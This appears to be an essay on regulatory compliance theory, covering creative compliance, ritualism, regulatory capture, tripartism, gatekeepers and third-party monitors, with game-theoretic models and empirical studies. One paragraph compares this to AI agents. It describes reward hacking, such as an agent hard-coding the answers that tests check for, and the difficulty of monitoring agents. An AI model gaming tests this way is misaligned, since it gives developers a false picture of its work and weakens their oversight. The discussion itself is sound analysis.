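# Third-party checks on formal compliance: public-interest groups, gatekeepers and independent monitors

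## Formal compliance, its purpose, and the case for a third party

A firm can obey a rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. In Britain, employers and employees both pay national insurance, a charge on wages. The charge did not apply to shares, so firms in the financial sector began to pay part of their staff's salaries as large bonuses in shares, which staff could turn into cash at once. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms then switched to fine wine, which also had a clear price and ready buyers but escaped the charge because it did not trade on a recognised exchange. This example comes from McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), a working paper on tax enforcement.

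The wine bonus is a case of formal compliance without substantive fidelity. Formal compliance means satisfying the wording of an obligation, or whatever measurable test stands in for it. Substantive fidelity means serving the obligation's purpose, which here was presumably that people should pay the charge on their earnings, whatever form those take. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2023) describes the reverse, people who kept to the spirit of the Covid-19 lockdown restrictions but not to their letter. An overseer who checks only the wording will approve the wine bonus and fault these people.

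One remedy is to add a third party, besides the overseer and the overseen, who may notice or stop what the overseer lets through. The case for adding one depends on why formal compliance departs from its purpose, and on why the overseer tends not to correct the problem alone.

### Creative compliance and ritualism

McBarnet calls the wine bonus creative compliance, which means deliberately arranging one's affairs to fit the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. This takes money or know-how, and usually lawyers. They search the law for gaps, which allow the reply "where does it say I can't do that?" They also look for exemptions they can reshape a client's business to fit, and for rigid definitions, which make it clear exactly what to avoid.

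The "orphan subsidiary", a device from the 1980s, shows how precisely companies can fit a scheme to the wording of a law. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its own accounts, so that investors could see the finances of the whole group. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. So A would set up B with two equal classes of shares, keep the ordinary shares and place the preference shares with its bank. A then owned exactly half of B. A and the bank each appointed half the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A could win every vote while keeping B's debts out of its own accounts.

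Parliament tried to solve the problem with a better rule. In 1989 it adopted a deliberately broad definition based on actual control, and refused to define it further so that lawyers would have less to work with. Companies responded with joint ventures split 50-50, in which they said neither partner exercised control, and the ventures stayed off both partners' accounts. McBarnet concludes that changes in the law are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because even a broad principle has to be put into words, and people who treat law as raw material will work on those words too. She favours a change of attitude among the regulated. That may well be right in the long run, but it offers little to an overseer who must deal this year with firms whose attitude has not changed.

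Regulatory ritualism is a different failing. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a study of nursing homes in three countries, uses the term for following accepted procedures while losing sight of the goals they serve. One American home, told to put goals into its residents' care plans, wrote that a resident would smoke in the room only three days a week. This gave the plan a goal but did not improve anyone's care.

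The idea goes back to the American sociologist Robert Merton, whose *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) separated the goals that a society holds up from the means it approves for reaching them. Someone who keeps the goal but drops the approved means is an innovator, and in Merton's account may well be a crook. Someone who drops the goal, perhaps because it seems out of reach, but still follows the approved means is a ritualist. Merton also described whole groups in which "the original purposes are forgotten" and the prescribed conduct becomes an end in itself, and gave the bureaucrat as an example. He added in a footnote that such groups may keep up a mythology in which the procedures still appear to serve their old purpose. Ritualism can therefore be sincere, and the nurse who fills in the form may believe that it is part of the care.

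The difference lies mainly in intention. The creative complier has to understand a rule's purpose to get around it, whereas the ritualist may have stopped thinking about the purpose at all. The two can overlap, since Braithwaite and colleagues also met administrators who knowingly built a paper trail to match what inspectors would look for. But the difference matters for the remedy. An opponent can attack the legal argument behind creative compliance, but has much less to attack in sincere ritualism, because the firm has followed the procedure and hidden nothing. The fault comes to light only when somebody checks the result itself.

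### Why the regulator misses both

Regulators have few staff. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace-safety law, had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to official figures in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The union federation AFL-CIO estimates that the agency can now inspect each workplace once every 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. Unions have an interest in making enforcement look weak, and the figure is an average, so an agency can visit dangerous workplaces more often. Even so, an inspector who visits anywhere near this rarely will not get to know a firm well enough to tell a working safety programme from one that exists only on paper.

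When inspectors do arrive, they depend heavily on what the firm shows them. "You can fool most inspectors on most standards with paper compliance," a nursing-home administrator told Braithwaite and colleagues. Inspectors depend on the firm even more in technical industries, because it may also employ most of the people who understand the evidence.

The need to show that it is doing its job may turn a regulator into a ritualist too. Metzenbaum (2015), in *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Measurement*, argues that regulators who do not measure outcomes run a high risk of being wasteful and ineffective. But the OECD's guidance on inspections notes that some outcomes are hard to measure, the data may be poor, and it is often unclear whether inspectors caused an improvement. Inspections, citations and fines are much easier to count. An agency that relies on those counts has little reason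 to reward an inspector who spends a week finding out whether tidy records reflect actual practice. Politicians add to the pressure because, as Braithwaite and colleagues observe, a minister cannot easily prove to voters that inspectors are using their judgement well, but can always point to a new rule or check.

These three weaknesses keep a regulator from seeing the problem. Even when it does see the problem, capture can keep it from acting. Capture means that a regulator comes to treat the interests of the party it oversees as its own, which can happen without a bribe. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* points to two causes. The "revolving door", the movement of people between an industry and the agency that regulates it, gives officials a reason to please future employers. The industry's hold on technical expertise leaves officials unable to judge whether a proposed solution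 serves the public. Long acquaintance between inspectors and firms can have a similar effect, though it also helps them cooperate usefully.

An honest, well-informed regulator may also hold back. After 1991 Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel had the power to challenge accounts that met the technical rules but failed to give a "true and fair view" of the company. McBarnet reports that by 2001 the panel had never used that power against creative compliance. Its members had reason to be cautious, because losing a case invites imitators and even winning one can do harm. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors won against directors who had included in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired but argued they controlled in substance. Other companies then cited the result to justify leaving orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts. Large scandals do not necessarily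 end this reluctance. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, argues that the government's enforcement strategy after the collapse of the energy company Enron did not directly address creative compliance.

Whether a clever scheme is lawful is unsettled until a court rules on it, and McBarnet notes that a firm's claim to have complied often succeeds only because nobody contests it. This is the strongest argument for a third party. Much creative compliance survives because the only body entitled to object has too few people, too little information or too much to lose.

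### Three kinds of third party

A public-interest group is an organisation that the state admits as a third player, alongside the regulator and the firm, to fight for the interest that a statute protects. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) prefer to say that such a group "contests" rather than "represents" that interest, because they doubt that anyone can say in advance who speaks for the public. The group can have a stake of its own. They suggest that the trade association of car-rental firms might be a suitable party to contest the quality of new cars, since its members buy so many of them. Such a group is the natural answer to capture because it can press its case even when the regulator would rather not. It is a less certain answer to ritualism, since Braithwaite and colleagues found that consumer groups, needing quick and visible victories to show their supporters,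 often campaigned for one more rule or form and so added to the ritualism they meant to fight.

A gatekeeper is a third party that can block misconduct by withholding a consent, certificate or service that the wrongdoer needs. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman popularized the term. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client. For example, an American company with publicly traded shares cannot file its annual report without the signature of an independent accountant. The accountant can therefore stop the filing by declining to sign, without having to persuade a regulator or win a lawsuit. A whistleblower has no such veto and can only tell someone else and hope that they act.

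A third-party monitor is anyone, other than the overseer and the party being overseen, who examines conduct and reports the findings. Such a monitor can make up for a regulator's lack of staff or access. But if the regulator is captured or afraid of the courts, the report may go unused unless it also reaches someone willing to act on it.

One body often fills more than one of these roles. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with the commission's order. The auditor acted as a monitor by examining Facebook's compliance and reporting on it, and as a gatekeeper because it could refuse to sign the reports that went to the commission every two years. Van Loo (2020) points out in *The New Gatekeepers* that this arrangement was weak because refusing to sign was the auditor's main sanction,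 and Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor.

The Facebook auditor had a legal mandate and the power to refuse, but these were not enough to make it independent. How much a third party adds depends on the answers to four questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

- What can the monitor see and do? A monitor that reads only the documents that the firm has chosen to hand over shares the regulator's handicap, and one that sees everything but can neither publish nor refuse may change nothing.
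- What does the overseer ask it to certify? A monitor that certifies that a procedure exists will certify a ritual in perfect good faith. The orphan subsidiary would have passed any audit that asked only whether the accounts met the statutory definition.
- Who pays the monitor, and who checks it? Corporate insiders who hire outside experts to vouch for their compliance, according to *Compliance Gatekeepers*, are using shareholders' money to "buy plausible deniability for themselves", and the experts have a revenue stream to protect. Anyone who appoints a guardian has to ask who will watch it.
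- Does the monitor fail together with the others? Two monitors add little to one if both rely on the same records, learned the same methods or fear the same client, since each will tend to miss what the other misses.

Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, face the same gap between wording and purpose. A developer cannot write down everything it wants from a system, so it trains and judges the system by a stand-in such as a test, a score or a written rule. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its test or reward without doing the intended task. For example, if a developer asks an agent to repair a faulty program and accepts a set of automatic tests as proof, the agent can pass by repairing the program or by inserting the particular answers the tests check for. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores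 well, so reward hacking requires no intention to deceive, and an observer may struggle to tell whether a given case is closer to the wine bonus or to the care plan. Developers also face the regulator's problem, because agents can produce more work than people can read, people rely partly on the agents' own accounts of it, and the pass rate is the easiest thing to count. A third party can examine an agent's work much as an auditor examines a firm's. That third party may also be an AI system, which makes the fourth question harder because the monitor and the agent may have learned from much the same data.

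## Tripartism: giving public-interest groups the regulator's powers

An inspector who expects to return to the same factory every year can cooperate with its managers. The inspector overlooks a trivial breach, the managers in return fix something more dangerous that no rule mentions, and each side can trust the other because both have something to lose next year. But repeated visits also let the managers learn how much the inspector will let pass. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from the dilemma that the conditions that foster cooperation also foster capture and corruption.

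*Responsive Regulation* discusses a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting when they regulated few companies, when those companies were all in one industry, when the same inspectors kept going back, and when many of the inspectors had worked in the industry themselves. These findings are equally consistent with fruitful cooperation and with capture, which shows how hard it is to tell the two apart.

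The usual precautions against capture are to rotate inspectors and narrow their discretion. Both weaken the relationship between inspector and firm, and so lose its benefits. An inspector who is new to a plant and must follow the rulebook cannot accept a cheaper and better way to cut its pollution. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship and the discretion, but include a third party in the inspector's dealings with the firm.

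### What the group gets

Tripartism gives a public-interest group three things:

- The group and all its members get access to all the information that the regulator has.
- The group gets a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
- The group gets the same standing as the regulator, meaning the same right to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Workplace safety is the simplest example. An elected union representative walks round the site with the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, and receives the report and any later letters. If the inspector declines to prosecute or to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can take the matter further alone. The right to prosecute has precedents. English law relied heavily on private prosecutors in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and the US Congress revived the idea for frauds against the federal Treasury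 shortly before *Responsive Regulation* appeared.

Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to pay for technical and legal advice for weak parties, because they do not think legal rights alone will help them. They intend the simple version of their proposal, in which one public-interest group takes part, only for enforcing existing rules, because they think a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones.

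### The pollution game

The argument for tripartism builds on a model in Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). An agency wants a firm to emit less pollution. The firm can cooperate, by working towards that goal even where the rules do not require it, or it can evade. The agency can enforce flexibly and overlook technical breaches, or insist on the letter of every rule. The table gives the pollution removed each year and the firm's yearly costs, including any fines and legal bills.

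| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Scholz based two of these outcomes on real cases in California, though the figures are rough. In one district, the agency unofficially let a firm change its production process, which cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, for much less money (100 tons, $2 million). In another, a firm fought the agency in court, then installed the smallest scrubber the law would accept and ran it at minimal efficiency (75 tons, $3 million). In the other two outcomes, which are hypothetical, a firm misleads a trusting agency and does very little, or an agency welcomes a firm's new process and then demands the scrubber as well.

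The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict and the firm saves $1 million by evading. If they meet only once, they will therefore end up with 75 tons at $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, they can avoid this outcome by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side stops, then retaliating until it cooperates again. Against a player using this strategy, cheating brings one good year and then a bad one. With Scholz's numbers, this can keep both sides cooperating if each values next year's result at more than half of this year's.

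Formal compliance results when the firm and the regulator both play tough. The firm with the smallest legal scrubber met the letter of the regulation but bypassed its spirit. Strict enforcement could make the firm buy a scrubber but not look for a better process, a difference of 25 tons a year in Scholz's figures.

Scholz also considered outside pressure on the agency. Suppose firms reward leniency with political support that the agency values as much as removing 26 tons of pollution. The agency then does better by being lenient whatever a firm does, so the firm can evade every year. Groups that benefit from regulation can use lawsuits and bad publicity to make the agency strict even with firms that cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite went further by building capture into the game and making the groups players in it.

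### Three forms of capture

In their model, a captured agency counts the firm's payoff as partly its own. To keep the algebra simple, they measure both sides' payoffs on one scale and use the same four values for each side. Each side gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if neither does. If only one side cooperates, it gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the other gets T (the temptation). T is the highest, followed by R, P and S.

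Let *a* be the weight that the agency puts on the firm's payoff, from 0 for no capture to 1 for complete capture. R and P do not change, because in those cases both sides receive the same amount anyway. The agency's other two payoffs become:

- S′ = *a*T + (1 − *a*)S, when the firm evades and the agency is lenient
- T′ = *a*S + (1 − *a*)T, when the firm cooperates and the agency is strict

As *a* rises, the agency loses less by letting a firm evade and gains less by harassing one that cooperates. It stops punishing evasion once S′ exceeds P, which happens when *a* exceeds (P − S)/(T − S). It stops harassing cooperative firms once T′ falls below R, which happens when *a* exceeds (T − R)/(T − S).

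If T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the agency stops punishing evasion when *a* is above 0.4, and stops harassing cooperative firms when *a* is above 0.2. Suppose the two sides start out hostile, so each gets 2, and the firm then lobbies until *a* is 0.3. With a cooperative firm, the agency now gets 4 from leniency and only 3.5 from strictness. With an evasive firm, it gets 1.5 from leniency and 2 from strictness. The firm can see that the agency will be lenient only if it cooperates, so it cooperates and both sides get 4. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. It does good because the uncaptured agency ignored the harm its strictness did to the firm, which is also part of society.

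If the firm lobbies until *a* is 0.5, the agency gets 2.5 from letting an evasive firm off and 2 from punishing it. The firm then evades and gets 5, and the public gets 0, an outcome called zero-sum capture. The firm has gained 3 and the public has lost 2, and the lobbying has also used up resources. The name is imprecise because the total can go up or down, but the result is unfair to honest competitors and to people who breathe the pollution.

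Inefficient capture leads to the same outcome but starts from cooperation. A cooperating firm discovers that the agency will no longer retaliate, and begins to cheat. In the example, the firm gains 1 and the public loses 4. These results assume that the two sides have equal payoffs, but a note in *Tripartism* shows that when payoffs differ, more capture still reduces both the agency's temptation to harass cooperative firms and its incentive to retaliate against cheats.

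The idea that some capture is good is original, but it depends heavily on the payoffs. The firm can stop at efficient capture only if the agency gives up harassment before it gives up punishment, which requires T − R to be smaller than P − S. In Scholz's figures the two are equal. If $1 million counts as much as 25 tons, both thresholds are one third, and an agency that passes them goes straight from being strict with everyone to being lenient with everyone. Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend that each party give the others' interests as much weight as its own, which means an *a* of 0.5. That is too high in the example above, and is safe only where a firm gains less by evading than the public loses, which they think is likely with pollution.

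### What more groups do to the price of capture

Now suppose that N groups have the same payoffs as an uncaptured agency, and that any one of them can sue the firm when the agency will not. The agency's leniency is then worth little to the firm unless every group is lenient too, so the effective level of capture is that of the least captured party. If each party costs the same to capture, the firm must pay N + 1 times as much as it would for the agency alone.

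In the example, zero-sum capture is worth 3 to a firm that starts from hostility, and efficient capture is worth 2. Suppose lobbying costs 1 per party for zero-sum capture and 0.6 per party for efficient capture.

| Groups | Zero-sum capture: cost and net gain | Efficient capture: cost and net gain | Firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, gains 2.0 | 0.6, gains 1.4 | Zero-sum |
| 1 | 2.0, gains 1.0 | 1.2, gains 0.8 | Zero-sum |
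| 2 | 3.0, gains 0 | 1.8, gains 0.2 | Efficient |
| 3 | 4.0, loses 1.0 | 2.4, loses 0.4 | Neither |

Three groups deter the harmful kind of capture, as Ayres and Braithwaite intend, but they also deter the useful kind, efficient capture, so the firm and the agency remain as hostile as before. The firm chooses efficient capture only when there are exactly two groups, and even then it gains very little. Different numbers in the example would widen or narrow the range of group counts that leads to efficient capture, but adding groups makes both kinds of capture less attractive to the firm and does not by itself distinguish between them.

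Ayres and Braithwaite recognize this difficulty and want to solve it with a shared culture in which regulators and groups disapprove of colleagues who harass cooperative firms and of those who let cheats off. Such a culture would encourage efficient capture and discourage the harmful kinds. It may well develop among people who meet every month, but it is an addition to the model, and much of the case for tripartism depends on it.

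The table may understate the firm's difficulty, because some people would refuse any bribe. *Responsive Regulation* asks what company would be foolish enough to offer one to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them has someone like him. The table may also overstate the difficulty, since a firm might reach several groups with one payment if they share a funder.

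A deeper objection, which *Responsive Regulation* accepts, is that firms do not always have to buy capture. Regulators may go easy on firms because they dislike conflict, or because they have come to believe that what is good for big business is good for the country. Tripartism has an answer to the dislike of conflict, since a regulator who is lenient towards a cheat now faces a quarrel with the public-interest group. It has less of an answer to the belief about big business, which the group's leaders may share. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their remedies are unlikely to serve the general welfare.

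*Tripartism* describes its case as "purely theoretical" and calls for trials in practice. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, likewise judges the theory very strong and the evidence less developed. Braithwaite is more confident on his website, where he argues that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The model does not support such a general claim, because in the example a firm would not try to capture even a lone regulator if zero-sum capture cost more than 3 and efficient capture more than 2.

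### Punishing the regulator who does not punish

A group can also influence a firm without suing it, by putting pressure on a regulator who lets the firm off. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this principle a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. *Responsive Regulation* cites Axelrod's 1986 simulations as evidence that metanorms can make compliance much more stable.

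Axelrod simulated a population of 20 players who repeatedly had the chance to cheat. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. Any player who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat. In each new generation, the strategies that had scored well became more common. Players who left the punishing to others kept their 2 points, so punishment died out and cheating took over. Axelrod then let players punish anyone who had seen cheating and done nothing, again giving up 2 points to take 9. He concluded that such metanorms could prevent cheating if the population started out favourably enough.

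Later work casts doubt on how long this lasts. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it for far longer than 1986 computers allowed. With Axelrod's own settings, metanorms failed to prevent cheating most of the time in the long run, wherever the population started. But another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports the original results. The simulations are therefore weak evidence for tripartism. They also model it poorly, because Axelrod's players were equals who gained nothing by punishing, whereas a public-interest group exists to press for enforcement and may win members by doing so.

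### Who guards the guardians?

Once a group has these powers, it is worth capturing too. In 1987, the sociologist Susan Shapiro described how people respond to each failure of trust by appointing another guardian, who then needs a guardian in turn, and so on without end.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose contestable guardianship, in which a rival can displace a corrupt monitor. They borrow the idea from the economics of contestable markets. A market with only one or two sellers may still have low prices if the sellers know that a high price would attract a new competitor. Similarly, a public-interest group may stay honest because another group wants its seat. Candidates within the group also compete to represent it, so tripartism gives the regulator's information to every member, not just the leaders. If a firm bribes the leaders of every existing group, the members have grounds to vote them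 out or to leave and found a new group. *Responsive Regulation* concludes that under perfect contestability the firm would have to pay an infinite number of bribes.

This does not require most members to pay attention. Few workers will read an inspection report on a notice board, but a handful may, and they may make a fuss if they dislike what they see. A group also does not need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which one of the two authors headed, had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the committees that wrote product standards. It turned down seats on many others "for the time being" but asked for their drafts and minutes, so the committees knew that it might still turn up.

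Perfect contestability is rare, though. Several studies found that American airline routes did not behave like contestable markets, as some economists had earlier thought they would. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this but reply that politics may be easier to open up than an industry. The political scientist Ross Cheit, whom they quote, thinks it matters who actually takes part, not who could in theory.

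Someone also has to choose which group gets the seat, and a government that wants to avoid trouble could pick the applicant least likely to cause it. *Responsive Regulation* mentions two ways to let citizens choose. Parties could announce before an election which groups they would admit, or the state could give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group and admit the groups with the most vouchers.

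Contestability makes the members the last guardians rather than ending the regress, so it works only if they can recognise a sell-out. That is difficult because going easy on a cooperative firm may look much the same from outside as going easy on a cheat, and an ambitious rival can call either a betrayal.

### The zealous group

A public-interest group that resists capture can still do damage if it is too zealous. In Scholz's game, such a group would demand the scrubber even after the firm had paid for the better process, and the firm would learn not to cooperate again. Scott also notes that overzealous groups may disrupt a regulator's measured approach.

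*Responsive Regulation* offers several reasons why a group might behave like this. Activists may enjoy seeing themselves as knights on white chargers. A group that thrives on conflict may lose donors and members if it becomes conciliatory, and some leaders may care more about a political career than about the cause. But the book's main explanation is that such groups are excluded. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued in 1964 that concentrated interests, such as an industry, get tangible benefits from politics while scattered publics, such as consumers, get symbolic ones. Consumers may celebrate a new law and find ten years later that nobody has enforced it. Leaders who cannot deliver tangible benefits have to offer their members symbolic victories.

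Exclusion also gives a group less reason to compromise. If regulators and firms normally make their deals in private, a group that gets a rare chance to intervene should take all it can, because the others may later undo any compromise without it. A group with a permanent seat in the negotiations has more to gain from restraint, because it will deal with the same people again.

A group that cannot tell whether a firm is cooperating also does better by punishing it. If the group puts the probability that the firm is cooperating at *b*, punishing gives it *b*T + (1 − *b*)P on average, and leniency gives it *b*R + (1 − *b*)S. Since T is greater than R and P is greater than S, punishing is better whatever the value of *b*. With the payoffs used above, the advantage is 2 − *b*, which is at least 1.

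Even a fully informed group would do better by punishing in a single round, as in any prisoner's dilemma, so this calculation does not justify sharing the regulator's information with the group. There is still a good case for sharing it, because the game repeats. An informed group can go easy on the firm when it cooperates and punish it when it does not. An uninformed group will sometimes punish a cooperative firm and sometimes spare a cheat, and both mistakes give the firm less reason to cooperate.

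The claim that taking part in negotiations will cure a public-interest group of zealotry is less secure. Competition for the group's place helps protect it from capture, but may also make it more zealous if rivals can win the place by calling every compromise a betrayal. *Responsive Regulation* expects members who can see the results of cooperation to vote the zealots out, but it also expects few members to read the reports. The courts offer some further protection, since a zealot who sues must persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the regulator.

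Ayres and Braithwaite are less worried about a group that simply asks for more than the law requires. Suppose a firm wants a standard 10 points below the legal one and the regulator wants the legal standard. If they split the difference, the result is 5 points too low. Now suppose a group with as much bargaining power as the firm wants a higher standard, and the outcome falls midway between the firm's demand and the group's. The result would be further from the law than before only if the group demanded more than 20 points above the legal standard. Ayres and Braithwaite think such extreme demands are unlikely, and they doubt that groups will often match industry in power.

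### Conduct that breaks none of the words

The bargaining argument assumes that the legal standard is right. That can't be assumed in cases of creative compliance, because the firm has already met the standard as written and the dispute is about the standard's purpose.

It also weakens the group's strongest power. Standing under a statute lets the group sue over breaches of it, and a firm that has kept to the wording may not have committed any. In Scholz's figures, a successful lawsuit can move an evasive firm from 50 tons to 75, the level that the smallest legal scrubber achieves, but not to 100. *Responsive Regulation* points out in a note that this limit is built into Scholz's game, which assumes that agencies cannot impose large fines on a firm that complies literally.

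Legal standing still has some value where the law is unsettled. A shareholders' group with the powers of Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel might have brought the challenges to creative compliance that the panel avoided. But a zealous group is also more likely than a cautious panel to bring a case it will lose.

Against schemes that are clearly within the wording of the rules, public-interest groups have to rely almost entirely on information and their seat at the table. Information is most useful against ritualism, especially when the group can add some of its own. *Responsive Regulation* gives the hypothetical example of a nursing home that agrees on a new system to stop food from getting cold before it reaches residents. The inspector returns only once a year, but the residents eat the food every day and will notice if the system fails, even if the home keeps perfect records. Information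 helps less when the regulator has only the firm's own documents and the group has nothing to add.

In negotiations, the group can ask for things that no rule requires, but whether the firm listens depends on what it stands to lose. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves argue that the other parties will take a group's views seriously only if it can go to court afterwards. If the firm knows that the group has no case, the group has much less influence. In a study of worksite safety committees that they cite, managers in serious disputes refused any change that the workers could not show the regulations required.

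The group may find other leverage in violations that inspectors usually overlook. Scholz observes that even the most safety-conscious construction projects have many technical violations, which inspectors overlook if the contractor takes reasonable precautions. This gives the contractor a reason to respect the purpose of the rules, because the group and the inspector could otherwise start to enforce all of them to the letter. That threat doesn't work against a firm whose lawyers have already made sure it complies with the letter of every rule. The group can also turn to publicity or campaign for a better rule, though rule-writing lies outside the simple version of tripartism.

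Tax is an especially hard case for tripartism. *Responsive Regulation* assumes that most statutes have a natural guardian, because some group must have fought to get them passed, but it makes an exception for tax law, which the state creates for its own needs. For corporate tax, it can suggest only campaigners such as Citizens for Tax Justice. Yet lawyers put a great deal of ingenuity into tax schemes such as paying bank staff bonuses in wine. No one notices the loss from such a scheme the way a nursing-home resident notices a cold dinner, because it is spread thinly across the whole public.

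## How public-interest monitors have worked in practice

Governments have seldom given a public-interest group all three powers of tripartism (information, a seat in meetings and standing to sue), and usually grant one or two. For example, a consumer representative may attend meetings but have no right to sue, while a whistleblower may be able to sue without having had a seat. Most of the evidence is therefore about single powers and offers only limited guidance on how they would work together.

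### Safety representatives

Workplace safety in Australia came closest to the full package. Most Australian states had adopted something like it by the time *Responsive Regulation* appeared. Victoria had 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

The Victorian evidence suggested that representatives were timid, whereas critics of tripartism had worried that they would be zealots. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research by Kit Carson and Cathy Henenberg for the view that most representatives would not start enforcement action against their employer, and they suggest that this would probably take salaried lawyers. This is unsurprising, since the representatives depend on the employer for their wages. The power to stop production may still have been useful, because it gives an employer more reason to listen to a worker, and the threat may work best when nobody has to carry it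 out. But the figure of 14,000 proves little either way, because a representative who never needs to use the power looks the same in the figures as one who is afraid to use it. The figure also doesn't show whether the representatives found anything that a good inspector would have missed.

A 1988 study by Joseph Rees examined American construction sites in the Cooperative Compliance Program, where committees of workers and managers did much of the inspecting themselves. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the safety regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that made workers miss work, so a site could obey every regulation and still have about half of those injuries.

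The committees mostly ignored the regulations. At a typical weekly meeting, someone raised a hazard, someone else suggested a remedy and the others nodded, without asking whether a regulation required it. The labour members also had influence with their workmates that the company's safety staff lacked. One worker admitted that he would lose his temper if the safety man corrected him, even when he knew he was wrong, because the safety man was "just not one of us".

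Rees's study is good evidence that a third party can close some of the gap between a rule and its purpose. But the committees dealt mostly with hazards that managers had no strong reason to defend. Nobody had designed those hazards to exploit a rule's wording, as the banks' advisers had designed the wine bonus. When managers relied on the letter of the regulations in serious disputes, workers sometimes deferred to them even on what the wording meant. One labour representative said a superintendent felt no need to explain his decisions and would just say, "This is the way it is boys."

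Rees's sites were also unusually favourable to cooperation, because the same people met every week about dangers that they all could see. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Empowering Stakeholders*, argues that collaboration between regulators, firms and interest groups works only in narrow settings of this kind. Seidenfeld examined three American schemes that had won overwhelming praise:

- negotiated regulation, in which an agency works out a new rule with the parties it will affect
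- citizen suits, in which private parties sue over breaches of the rules
- Project XL, in which the Environmental Protection Agency offered individual facilities more flexible rules in return for better results

None of them passed Seidenfeld's test for true collaboration, which required that participants seek a real consensus rather than an advantage in some longer fight, and that every significantly affected group have a representative. Seidenfeld concluded that collaboration needs, at a minimum, a local issue and groups willing to cooperate. The mainstream groups must also be able to keep out fringe groups that might want to wreck the process.

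That last condition conflicts with contestable guardianship, in which the threat of a rival keeps the incumbent honest. If incumbents can exclude anyone they consider fringe, captured incumbents can exclude an honest rival. The criticism is otherwise strong, and Rees's findings fit it at least as well as they fit tripartism. But it applies mainly to taking part in negotiations, because a group can read documents or sue without anybody's agreement.

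### Do unions make enforcement worse?

Statistical evidence from the same period is less favourable to tripartism. Scholz's *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (1991) compared how well the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) prevented injuries across 34 states. Enforcement was more effective where inspectors were toughest on the worst firms, as tit-for-tat theory predicts, but less effective where labour was more involved.

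Scholz measured labour's involvement by the number of complaints per worker that OSHA received. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that cause and effect may run the other way, since workers have more to complain about where inspectors are failing to protect them. This is a good reply, and a simple comparison between states cannot rule it out. They add that a mere right to complain is closer to exclusion than to tripartism. American workers were roughly in that position. *Liberalism at Work*, a study of the politics of US workplace regulation, argues that Congress made their protection depend on the agency's enforcement, and therefore on the political balance of the moment. If this second reply is right, Scholz's study is weak evidence against tripartism, and it would have been weak evidence whatever it found.

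Complaints may also help even when they do not lead to punishment. *Can government facilitate cooperation?*, another study of OSHA inspections, compares two theories of how inspections make workplaces safer. The first is that an inspection reduces injuries only if it leads to a penalty. The second is that an inspection that follows a complaint can reduce injuries by showing managers that their workers do not trust them, which gives both sides a reason to deal with the problem. If the second theory is right, a group with no power to punish can still improve safety.

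A harder objection is that unions have their own interests. Workplace safety offers an example of the subtle influence discussed in *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* (1993), with no bribery or zealotry involved. The Cato Institute's 1979 article *Politics Polarity Limits OSHA Reform* refers to labour's desire for "specifications that job stewards can police". A steward can measure a guardrail in a minute, but cannot so easily tell whether the employer takes falls seriously. A union therefore has an honest reason to ask for detailed rules, but these are also the easiest rules for a firm to satisfy on paper. A group's interest may also conflict more directly with the public's. *Responsive Regulation* itself criticises Australian car makers and their unions for joining forces to keep tariffs high at consumers' expense.

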